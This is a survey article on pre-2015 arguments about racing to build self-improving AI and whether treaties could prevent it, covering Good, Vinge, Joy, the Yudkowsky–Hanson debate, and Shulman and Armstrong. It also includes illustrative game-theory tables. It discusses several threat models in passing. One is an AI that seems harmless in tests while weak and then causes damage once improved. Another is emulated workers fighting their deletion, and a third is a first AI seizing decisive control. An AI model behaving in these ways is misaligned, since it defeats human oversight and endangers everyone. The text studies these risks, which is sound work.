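# Informal arms-control analyses of intelligence explosions before 2015

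## The ideas the early writers started from

Between 2008 and 2014, a few philosophers, economists, lawyers and independent researchers asked whether governments and companies would race each other to build self-improving artificial intelligence, and whether a treaty, a regulator or a joint project could prevent that race. They combined two older subjects, intelligence explosions and arms control. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in machine capability once AI systems can design better AI systems. *Arms control* means agreed limits on a military technology, with ways to check compliance and respond to violations. The analyses were informal in that the writers reasoned in prose, mostly by comparison with nuclear weapons, and seldom built mathematical models.

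The early writers borrowed most of their starting ideas. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. The debate over whether anyone could prohibit one came from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge in 1993 and the computer engineer Bill Joy in 2000.

### Good's argument for an explosion

The idea that machines might surpass people is about as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good added a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent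 machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones.

The philosopher David Chalmers later filled in a step that Good had left to the reader. In *The Singularity* (2010), he argued that people design the first machine that is more intelligent than they are. That machine is better at design than they are, so it can design something better than the best they can design. Since the machine itself is the best they can design, it can design something better than itself, and its successor can do the same.

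Chalmers also divided the argument that AI will reach superintelligence into three claims, so that a critic has to say which one is false. The first is that there will be human-level AI. The second is that, soon after, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person. The third is that, soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. Good's mechanism supports the third claim, and he supported the second with a remark about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build it could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He didn't derive the factor of two, but his underlying idea that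 engineers have no natural reason to stop at human intelligence seems right whatever the true cost.

Chalmers qualified all three claims with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, and his examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Arms control is a form of active prevention, so the writers of 2008 to 2014 were in effect writing about this qualification.

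How far and how fast the process runs depends on how much each machine improves on the last, and Good gives no figures for this. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink too quickly from one generation to the next. If the first redesign yields a machine 10 percent more intelligent, the next adds 5 percent, and the next 2.5 percent, with the gain halving each time, then every machine still designs a better one, as Good says, but intelligence levels off about 21 percent above its starting point.

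Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which each generation of AI designers runs faster than the last. Either could happen without the other. Suppose the designers need two years of their own working time to produce successors that run twice as fast. The first generation takes two calendar years, the second one year, the third six months, and the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … sums to four. If each generation is also 10 percent more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. Chalmers acknowledges that physics rules out infinite speed and intelligence, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

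Good opened his paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but said little more about that condition. He granted that the machine's enormous value might be positive or negative, and that the human race might become redundant.

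In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) also briefly considered who should own advanced AI. He wanted there to eventually be a single machine under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. He supposed, half-jokingly, that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge. This is an early proposal for international control of advanced AI, but it doesn't address the difficult question of why either government would let its machine attend the summit.

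### Fast and local, or slow and shared

People who accept Good's argument can still picture the explosion very differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had been writing about AI since the 1990s, expected "a fast, local increase in capability". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of his predictions, quotes a passage in which "fast" means weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "Local" means that the increase happens inside one system or project, which ends up far ahead of everything else on earth. The economist Robin Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view as one in which many people improve many technologies over decades or longer, and each invention is a starting point for others.

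The speed of an intelligence explosion doesn't determine how widely it is shared. A fast explosion might be widely shared if its methods leaked within days, and a slow one might stay inside a single firm that kept its lead for years. The cases that matter most for arms control are the two extremes, fast and local or slow and shared. If the explosion is fast and local, a project a few months ahead may finish before its rivals or any inspector notices, so an agreement is useful only if it is already working when the explosion starts. Breaking the agreement would also bring a vast advantage. If the explosion is slow and shared, governments have years to see what is happening and react, and a small lead is worth less. But thousands of firms in dozens of countries then have the capability, and a treaty has to cover all of them.

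### What arms control consists of

An arms-control agreement limits what the parties may build, own or do. *Verification* is checking whether they comply. *Enforcement* is penalizing or stopping violations once someone has found them.

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, states that join without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure and count the nuclear material in those states. The agency can report violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Enforcement has been the weak point. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept its weapons despite two decades of sanctions.

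In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan grew out of a proposal that states hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The UN never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Writers on AI often return to this episode because it is the closest states have come to replacing an arms race with a joint project.

Nuclear verification relies on physics, since bomb material is rare and explosions are easy to detect. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), the computer engineer Bill Joy compared the nuclear situation of 1945 with the technologies of his own day, and observed that radioactivity is easy to measure and that military and civilian nuclear work were "reasonably separable".

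Nuclear technology is also *dual-use*, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, so banning one threatens the other. The centrifuges that enrich uranium to a few percent for a power station can enrich it to around ninety percent for a bomb, but inspectors can detect the difference by testing a sample. No comparable test distinguishes a program meant for a hospital from one meant for an army, and the same program may well serve both. The early writers had another reason for pessimism about inspection. Chalmers thought the main obstacle to human-level AI was software, and the Singularity Institute, the research group for which Yudkowsky worked, suspected the same. If they were right, the decisive step might be an idea that fits on a memory stick, and inspectors would have no large equipment to look for.

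### Can anyone forbid it?

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Vinge (1993) argued that if it was possible at all, no one could prevent it, even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling, he wrote, that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

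Vinge makes the argument in one paragraph and asserts part of it without proof. It is hard to dispute that a ban in one country leaves other countries free to continue. But Vinge also means his conclusion to hold when all governments are afraid, and that requires a further premise, that somebody would cheat and get away with it. Whether they would depends on verification and enforcement. Vinge discusses neither, and his only example of a prohibition comes from fiction.

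Vinge's second argument, which later writers used at least as much as the first, is about competition. He thought that if people built a superhuman machine with rules strict enough to make it safe, it would be clearly less able than one without them, and human competition would then favour the more dangerous model. This is an early sketch of what this literature calls a *race dynamic*, in which each project cuts safety work because it fears being overtaken. The argument assumes that safety measures reduce performance, which may be true of some and false of others.

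Vinge compared people's role in an intelligence explosion to that of someone starting an avalanche, who can't stop it but has some choice over how it begins.

Joy, a founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, knew how strong the competitive pressure was but drew the opposite conclusion. His essay, published in *Wired* in April 2000, dealt with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because their products could copy themselves, and a small group with the right knowledge could misuse them without rare materials or large facilities. He considered whether people could leave the planet or build defensive shields, and rejected both ideas. He called instead for *relinquishment*, which meant deliberately giving up a line of research because of its dangers, or, in his words, "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He wanted this to happen soon because he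 feared an arms race over these technologies, which he thought would be very hard to end once it began.

Joy wanted a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering cyberspace as well as physical sites. Scientists would take an oath and be ready to blow the whistle. He acknowledged that verification would be difficult, and expected companies to resist it to protect their secrets and citizens to protect their privacy. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future (2000)*, a reply that appeared within weeks, called his thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic.

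Joy's evidence that relinquishment can work was the United States' unilateral and unconditional decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. This precedent is weaker than he suggests. The convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing. More importantly, by Joy's own account, the United States gave up these weapons because it judged that developing them would make it less secure, because they are expensive to invent and cheap to copy. A country in that position is better off stopping even if its rivals continue. Vinge claims that AI is different because whoever stops alone loses.

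In economics and political science, a *collective action problem* arises when all the members of a group would be better off if everyone held back, but each gains by going ahead whatever the others do. They end up with a result none of them wanted unless something changes what each stands to gain or lose.

Joy and Vinge disagree less about human nature than it first appears. Joy's argument requires either that AI is dangerous enough to its own builders to be worth giving up even if others don't, or that verification and enforcement can change the incentives. Vinge's argument works only if both claims are false. Neither writer worked through whether they hold for AI in particular.

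### Who took up the question, and who was reading

Most of the early writers worked at or around two small institutes. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, in California, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It did not claim to know when an intelligence explosion would come, and said it wanted to make the consequences good. Carl Shulman wrote for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the mathematician Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Among the others, Hanson and the law professor John McGinnis worked at American universities, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy worked with the researcher Kaj Sotala, and the essayist Brian Tomasik published largely on his own website.

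The early writers published on blogs, in conference papers, and in an edited volume. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Much of the discussion afterwards took place on LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky founded. In the edited volume, *Singularity Hypotheses*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued that human-level AI could lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole.

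Academics mostly stayed out of the debate about intelligence explosions. Chalmers, writing in a philosophy journal in 2010, regretted that it had taken place largely in internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops, and guessed that its speculative nature had put scholars off. Hardly any policymakers read this work. Chalmers did speak about it at the US Army's academy, West Point, but he was giving a philosophy talk to a military audience, not briefing treaty negotiators. The ideas reached a wider readership only with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* described the book as bringing philosophical rigour to ideas from "the margins of academic thought", and suggested that readers may have responded strongly because AI had begun to make striking advances.

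## Yudkowsky and Hanson on acting alone or together (2008)

Vinge had argued that no one could prevent superhuman AI even if every government wanted to. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press collection that Bostrom co-edited, Yudkowsky asked the narrower question of how many people a plan for reducing the danger needs. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he could find no major works on the subject to cite. In late 2008, he and Hanson debated whether AI development would be a race that one group wins outright, and whether saying so makes things worse.

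### How many people a plan needs

Yudkowsky (2008) distinguished three kinds of strategy. A *unanimous* strategy fails disastrously if even one person or small group refuses to go along. A *majoritarian* strategy needs the cooperation of most members of a large existing group, such as a country's voters or the states in the United Nations, but can survive some refusals. A *local* strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to carry out a particular task.

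Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable. He thought majoritarian ones sometimes succeed, but take decades and a good deal of luck. He found local ones usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than pushing through a global political change. He classed speeding up a good technology as a local strategy and slowing down a dangerous one as a difficult majoritarian strategy, while halting one altogether tends to require unanimity. Joy's relinquishment is therefore among the strategies he considered unworkable.

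Which strategies can work depends on two facts outside anyone's control: whether a single badly built AI can destroy humanity, and whether a *Friendly* AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals reliably make it good for people, can prevent that. If no single AI can do catastrophic damage and a majority of Friendly AIs can hold off the rest, a majoritarian strategy is enough. Laws could require researchers to publish their safety plans and could penalize those whose AIs cause harm, and humanity would survive the occasional lawbreaker. If one AI can destroy humanity and no Friendly AI can stop people from building one AI after another, humanity is doomed. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck, in which the ace of clubs eventually comes up.

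Yudkowsky thought a third case most likely, in which the first AI to cross some key threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself, can either wipe out humanity or protect it from every later AI. He called this a *first-mover effect*. It would then be enough for one group to build a Friendly AI before anyone else builds a careless one.

If Yudkowsky is right about the first-mover effect, coordination looks either hopeless or unnecessary. If every country but one bans self-improving AI, the holdout's AI decides everyone's future, so the ban has to be unanimous, which Yudkowsky thought impossible. But if a careful group finishes first, its AI protects every country, including those that never signed anything, and no ban is needed.

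This conclusion depends on sharp jumps in machine intelligence, which Yudkowsky thought likely, though he admitted he couldn't calculate how likely. If AI improves gradually instead, the leader always has close rivals, and laws have time to work. He also argued to readers who were unsure that a plan designed for slow AI would fail catastrophically if there were a first-mover effect, whereas work on Friendly AI would still be useful if AI developed slowly. Whether this justifies preparing for a sharp jump depends on the resources the preparation would take.

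Even if sharp jumps do occur, the three categories make treaties look weaker than they are, because Yudkowsky doesn't separate everyone agreeing to a rule from everyone obeying it. A few powerful states can impose a rule on people who never agreed to it, just as a legislature imposes laws against theft. Enforcement would have to be nearly perfect, since a single failure could be fatal, but how hard that is depends on how many groups can build the technology. If each group independently has a 95 percent chance of complying, the chance that all comply is about 36 percent with 20 groups and 77 percent with 5.

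A temporary treaty may also be enough. If a careful project needs ten years and a careless one needs five, a ban that delays the careless one by six years lets the careful one finish first, even if the ban then collapses. Slowing rivals can therefore be part of a plan to build carefully.

### Firms, governments and small leads

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, much of the argument about races concerns *whole brain emulation*, software that copies a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Yudkowsky used it to show how valuable a small lead might be. In his example, several teams race to emulate a researcher, and one succeeds a day before the others. Its emulated researchers run at 10,000 times human speed, so one hour gives them about fourteen months to work on their own software. They use that time to reach 100,000 times human speed, and the next hour gives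 them more than eleven years. By the following day, the other teams are too far behind to catch up.

Yudkowsky didn't expect this future because he thought someone would first use such powerful computers to build a dangerous AI. He granted that if the first emulations ran at a hundredth of human speed, a one-day lead would be worth nothing. The value of a lead therefore depends on how much spare computing power exists when someone makes the key discovery.

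Shulman, in a guest post, put a similar idea into an equation. Let *s* be a project's stock of knowledge about emulation, measured in researcher-years, *h* its computing hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project then has *h* × *e* researchers at work, so its knowledge grows at the rate

ds/dt = h · e(s)

where *e* depends on *s* because better knowledge makes emulations cheaper to run. Suppose *e* is proportional to *s*, and the project doubles its knowledge every year. With ten times the hardware it doubles its knowledge ten times a year, a gain of about a thousandfold. If *e* grows only with the square root of *s*, the percentage growth rate keeps falling, and extra hardware speeds up the project without causing an explosion. Shulman expected early emulation research to be closer to the explosive case, but no one had data on how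 *e* would behave.

He thought the hardware would probably come from a government. A state could give its own project a large share of the country's server farms. If a private firm succeeded openly, the state would use national security laws to seize the technology, so a firm that foresaw this would have reason to hide its success. It could sell music, games and books online without revealing that emulations had produced them, or make secret deals with a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled computers.

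Nationalization would help arms control in one way, since a handful of governments can sign a treaty more easily than thousands of firms can. But the fear of nationalization gives firms a reason to be secretive, which makes verification harder.

Hanson replied that Shulman had made a basic economic mistake. He argued that profits from emulations give a firm no special advantage in finding the next improvement, because anyone with money can invest in research. Shulman answered that the leading firm gets more research for each dollar, because it alone can run cheap emulated researchers on rented computers. The economist James Miller, who also wrote a guest post, pointed out that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Miller's point holds if the rival is close enough behind to catch up in time, but borrowing doesn't help a rival that would need years to reproduce a breakthrough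 that the leader exploits in weeks.

Shulman also doubted that the market Hanson expected would stay peaceful. In it, owners of capital rent computers to vast numbers of emulations that earn barely enough to pay for them. When a better worker appears, the old ones can't pay and lose their hardware. Shulman imagined millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, learning that cheaper copies of Bob are about to replace them, and asked why the Alices would accept deletion when they could fight. If the owners can make them accept it, someone could use equally obedient emulations to take over the world. Hanson could answer that rival armies and laws would prevent this, but then trade alone would not be keeping the peace.

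Miller's own post was about governments. He expected the first emulation to need billions of dollars of hardware and to think at perhaps a tenth of human speed. It would change little by itself, but because computers keep getting cheaper, everyone would realize that cheap emulations were coming. Governments would then spend trillions on efforts like the Manhattan Project. Miller feared that the American and Chinese militaries would end up in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a collective action problem with two parties, and that both would take risks they would rather avoid. He hoped America would be too far ahead for China to try, but he doubted it because China was growing so fast.

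Miller's scenario leaves more room for diplomacy than Yudkowsky's, because governments could negotiate during the years of warning that start the race.

### "Total Tech Wars"

Hanson answered these arguments on 29 November 2008 in a post called "Total Tech Wars". He argued that every new technology benefits some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a conflict, and even as a total war in which the other side wants complete victory and every gain for them is a loss for us. People who believe this stop sharing technology, tolerate little dissent at home and put everything into winning. Their rivals then have to respond in kind, so a total war, Hanson wrote, "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists".

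Hanson called emulation the largest disruption he could foresee, and accepted that a group making the final breakthrough when computers were already cheap could gain enormous wealth. But he pointed out that most conflicts take place within systems of peace and property, where winners rarely hurt others much by spending their gains. In his view, anyone who thought emulation or AI would be different had to explain why. He also thought people were biased towards seeing technology as war. He wrote that governments had wasted money on many projects because they overestimated the advantage of being first, though he named no examples.

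Hanson had suggested an alternative earlier that month. He listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, including some that narrow the gap, such as information leaks, shared technical standards and firms owning large stakes in one another. He advised anyone who feared domination by one competitor to promote factors like these. They would work somewhat like arms control, but would make losing less harmful rather than limit what anyone may build.

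Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "total war", which he found inflammatory and inaccurate. He preferred "winner-take-all", and in his reply the next day he defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give some local group the option of becoming a *singleton*, Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. A group with that option might decline it, or use it without harming anyone. Yudkowsky added that he had tried to give altruistic projects less to fight over by proposing that a Friendly AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Rival projects then wouldn't have to fight over whether to build a libertarian AI or a social-democratic one.

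Hanson was not persuaded that the wording was the problem. He replied that someone who publicly announces he is building an AI that will take over the world seems to be declaring total war, whatever he wants the AI to do afterwards.

They also differed on singletons. Yudkowsky feared a future without one, in which countless powerful agents waste resources on defence and no one can stop the worst of them from torturing captive minds. If AI couldn't improve fast enough to take over, he wanted emulations to set up a central constitutional order under majority vote. Hanson accepted that some singletons might be desirable, but worried that creating one might require war.

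### Whether talk can create the race

Yudkowsky's best reply to the charge of self-fulfilling prophecy was to distinguish three possibilities. Progress might be smooth enough that no project dominates even if none share their discoveries. It might be steeper, so that projects stay level if they share but one pulls ahead if they don't. Or it might contain cliffs, where a single discovery lets one project take over even if all earlier discoveries were shared. He said a prophecy can fulfil itself only in the second case, because that is the only case where the outcome depends on whether projects trust one another enough to share. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged in the second case and AI in the third.

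This seems right as a defence of the winner-take-all claim. If AI development contains a cliff, denying it will not remove it. A belief's bad effects are not evidence that it is false. Hanson also said he didn't want to forbid anyone from discussing the possibility. His warning puts the burden of proof on Yudkowsky but doesn't show that Yudkowsky is wrong.

But Yudkowsky's reply concerns only who ends up dominant. In all three cases, beliefs about winning also affect how carefully people build and whether they attack each other. If progress is smooth, two governments that wrongly believe in a cliff may cut their safety work, or even go to war, in pursuit of dominance that neither can achieve. Miller had reminded Hanson that the mathematician John von Neumann advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union. Hanson's example was a person who shows that he means to squash an ant but badly underestimates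 how the ant can respond. In a world where AIs can't easily take over, he wrote, projects that announce such plans could cause serious conflict.

Yudkowsky's insurance argument leaves out the harm that a public plan to build the first AI and let it decide humanity's future might do, even if sharp jumps never come. Technical work on Friendly AI may do no harm in that case.

How much harm talk can do depends on how much a state gains by racing. Hanson and Miller gave no figures, but their views fit two simple games. The numbers below are invented and show how well one state does in each situation.

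| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if Hanson is right | 3 | 2 |
| Race, if Miller is right | 5 | 2 |

If Hanson is right, racing is the better choice only against a rival who races. If the rival goes slowly with probability *p*, going slowly is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Going slowly is therefore better whenever *p* is above two-thirds, and talk that lowers a government's estimate of *p* from 80 to 60 percent can start a race that neither side wanted. If Miller is right, racing is worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* for any *p*. Reassuring talk is then useless, and the states need an agreement that changes the payoffs.

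Miller's dilemma requires that racing be worthwhile even though the racer's own AI might kill its makers. Suppose that two careful states each have an even chance of winning, and that a state racing alone has a 90 percent chance. If haste also brings a 50 percent chance that the winning AI destroys everyone, the racer's chance of winning and surviving is only 45 percent, and it does better to go slowly. Yudkowsky's chapter can therefore weaken the dilemma by warning about the danger of haste, but it also makes the dilemma worse by discussing the size of the prize.

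The practical effects of such talk are hard to judge. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a later forum discussion, one participant sees a strong case that publicizing the dangers of AI made it arrive sooner. They also credit the publicity with helping to build the field of alignment, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and have mixed feelings about the result.

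The remaining disagreement is whether AI development contains a cliff. Yudkowsky expected large gaps between projects because AI depends heavily on insights and because projects' designs differ too much for them to easily use each other's discoveries. The second reason has not held up so far. Most large language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and companies routinely copy one another's methods. A later discovery could still end this pattern. *The Polarity Problem*, a later philosophical paper, examines how likely it is that a single superintelligence would shape the future, given that at least one power-seeking AGI exists. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans do.

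Hanson mainly doubted that an intelligence explosion would be over before other teams could catch up or react, because growth that fast would be far out of line with earlier growth. He said he would accept most of the strategy if he could believe in such an explosion. He agreed that "if one cannot prevent AI attempts by all others", the only reasonable course is to try to be first with a Friendly AI.

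That condition is the question of arms control, which the debate barely covers. Yudkowsky mentioned in passing that projects might make binding agreements in advance and enforce them by examining source code or continuous monitoring. Shulman went a little further in a comment, writing that an unstable race for a winner-take-all technology leaves a choice between trusting the leading developer's motives and measures such as "treaties backed by inspection". He said he would prefer the treaties, but didn't say what the inspectors would look for.

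## Shulman and Armstrong on why states would race (2009–2011)

The year after the debate with Hanson, Shulman compared AI with nuclear weapons in a conference paper, *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). The paper began with a disagreement about regulating AI research. Several authors wanted regulation to slow the research and give people more time to make intelligent machines safe. Others, who expected an intelligence explosion, replied that regulation would fail because countries compete with each other, and some of them cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation.

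In the abstract, the only part of the 2009 paper discussed here, Shulman promises to explain how AI differs from the nuclear case but doesn't list the differences. He and Armstrong list them in "Arms Races and Intelligence Explosions", an extended abstract they wrote in 2011 for the website of the edited volume *Singularity Hypotheses*. The similar titles have caused some confusion about authorship. In an essay on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, Tomasik credits the 2009 paper to both men, but the paper's catalogue entry lists only Shulman. Armstrong's name probably came from the 2011 text.

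Shulman and Armstrong argued that a small lead in AI could bring a huge military advantage, that AI research could cause a catastrophe by accident, and that an AI treaty would be harder to verify and enforce than a nuclear one. They concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate.

### How a lead of months could become decisive

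Shulman and Armstrong worried more about how quickly new weapons might arrive than about the use of AI in weapons. They thought drones and other automated systems did little to upset the balance between the leading militaries, because a state that is slightly behind can still deter its rivals with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But a state might launch an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, gain a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, and use it to start an intelligence explosion. A rival only months behind could then lag by many technological generations until its own explosion began. They thought a gap that large was much more likely than any single new generation of weapons to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

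How far behind the rival falls depends on the length of the lead and on how much the explosion speeds up research. If military technology normally advances one generation every ten years and the explosion makes research a hundred times faster, a six-month lead is worth fifty years of ordinary research, or five generations. If research is only ten times faster, the same lead is worth five years, and the rival's existing missiles probably still work as a deterrent. So a lead of a few months is decisive only if the speedup is very large.

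Shulman and Armstrong looked to nuclear history for evidence of how long a lead might last. The United States tested its first bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project and British scientists had worked on it, yet both countries took years to catch up. If research sped up even tenfold, a four-year lead would equal forty years of research at the normal pace.

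These dates may exaggerate how long an AI lead would last. Spies could tell Soviet scientists how to build a bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors to make the plutonium. Someone who steals the files of a trained AI system needs only the computers to run it and people who know how to use it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) considered it impossible for current security to stop states from stealing such files. They cited a five-level security scale, on which the top level means a company can keep out the best-funded state attackers, and wrote that AI companies generally reach level two or three. If that doesn't change, a rival could erase most of a lead with a single theft.

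A country also has to turn research into equipment. To disarm a nuclear power safely, the leading country must find and destroy nearly all of its warheads, including those on submarines, or intercept the ones it misses. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might make submarines visible, locate mobile missile launchers or design a missile defence that works. But the country would still have to manufacture such a system in large numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite earlier work that found AI unlikely to bring quick military dominance, and add that progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. An explosion confined to software might therefore give a country excellent designs long before it could build them.

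Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubted that any single step in AI capability would let a state dominate rivals one step behind. It might need to be fifteen steps ahead. Shulman and Armstrong likewise expected disarmament to require a lead of many generations, but they thought a fast explosion would create one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answered that the faster an explosion runs, the more likely people are to lose control of the AI, and a state that has lost control of its AI can't use it to dominate others.

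Specialists haven't settled whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, collects expert papers on the question.

In the 2011 abstract, Shulman and Armstrong also argued that the United States, which was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, could have kept its monopoly only with enormous spending and loss of life. They thought a large speedup would let the leader in AI keep its monopoly with far less of both. A state might then race even if it didn't want to dominate anyone, because it didn't trust its rivals with that much power. It would also want its own government to control any system capable of starting an intelligence explosion.

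Miller, who had worried in 2008 about a race between the American and Chinese militaries, later gave a similar account of what the winner would gain. In a passage from his book *Singularity Rising*, quoted in the forum discussion *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, he wrote that the first nation with an obedient superhuman AI could immediately shut down its rivals' AI projects. Like Shulman and Armstrong in their argument for a monopoly, he assumed that the AI would do what its owner wanted.

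### A danger that everyone shares

The Manhattan Project offers little guidance about a race in which the research itself is dangerous. Some of its scientists wondered whether a nuclear test could start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on earth. Informal calculations suggested that this was extremely unlikely, and a more formal study in 1946 agreed. Shulman and Armstrong noted that the tests had already taken place by then, so the study would have come too late to protect anyone if it had found a serious danger. Since the risk looked tiny, no government had to decide whether to accept a serious chance of human extinction to get a decisive weapon.

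Hendrycks and colleagues read the same episode more hopefully. In their account, J. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable, and Compton answered three in a million. They want states to apply a similar standard to AI. But the calculations had put the risk below Compton's limit, so he never had to give up the bomb to stay within it. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 percent or more if the alternative were falling behind.

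Shulman and Armstrong thought the danger from AI was much harder to dismiss. They relied on AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to acquire more resources and better defences, because both make most goals easier to achieve. Such an AI might appear harmless in safety tests while it is weak, then cause great damage once it has improved itself. Shulman and Armstrong thought a careful, centralized project with plenty of time could very probably avoid this by abandoning a dangerous design for a safer one.

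A project in a race might not have the time. More computing power lets AI systems think faster or run as more copies. Either speeds up research, but also makes the systems impossible for people to supervise in detail. Systems that make their own decisions at that speed need very general rules, which make their behaviour harder to predict and constrain. Shulman and Armstrong also expected the states most optimistic or careless about the risk to take the lead.

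Shulman and Armstrong recognized that an AI race poses a collective action problem, because an accident would threaten all of humanity while most of the benefits of finishing first would go to the winner. The winner still runs the same risk of extinction as everyone else, so it has some reason to be careful. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how much it would gain by winning and how bad it thinks losing would be.

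The following example illustrates this with invented numbers. Two equally capable projects each choose to be careful or hasty. If a careful project wins, there is a 10 percent chance of disaster, and if a hasty one wins, there is a 40 percent chance. A hasty project always beats a careful one, and two projects that make the same choice each have an even chance of winning. A project values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe victory at *v*. If both are careful, each can expect

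0.9 × (½ + ½*v*) = 0.45 × (1 + *v*)

If one project is hasty and the other careful, the hasty one wins and has an expected payoff of 0.6, while the careful one has an expected payoff of 0.6*v*. If both are hasty, each has an expected payoff of 0.3 × (1 + *v*). The table gives the results for a project that would hate to lose and for one that would mind much less.

| What a project can expect | *v* = 0.2 | *v* = 0.8 |
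|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Hasty, against a careful rival | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Careful, against a hasty rival | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Both hasty | 0.36 | 0.54 |

When *v* is 0.2, each project does better by being hasty, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up with 0.36 instead of 0.54, and the risk of disaster rises from 10 to 40 percent. This is Miller's prisoner's dilemma with the accident risk included.

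When *v* is 0.8, haste is no longer the better choice against a careful rival, because it yields 0.60 while caution yields 0.81. Haste is better only if 0.6 is greater than 0.45 × (1 + *v*), that is, if *v* is below 1/3. Anything that makes losing less bad, such as an agreement to share the benefits, therefore makes caution more attractive.

Raising *v* doesn't solve the problem completely. Against a hasty rival, haste remains the better choice for any *v* below 1, since a careful project would lose and the risk of disaster is 40 percent either way. When *v* is above 1/3, the better choice depends on how much a project trusts its rival to be careful, as in the game that fitted Hanson's view. At *v* = 0.8, a project does better to be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful too is above about 22 percent. At *v* = 0.5, the threshold is 67 percent.

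The example also shows why Shulman and Armstrong worried about optimists. Suppose that *v* is 0.8, but one project wrongly believes that haste carries only a 15 percent risk. It expects 0.85 from rushing ahead of a careful rival and 0.81 from being careful, so it rushes, and this one misjudgement makes the real risk of disaster 40 percent, however cautious the rival is. But a well-informed project would not rush against a careful rival if haste brought more than a 55 percent chance of disaster, even if it considered losing as bad as extinction.

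### What the 2013 model added

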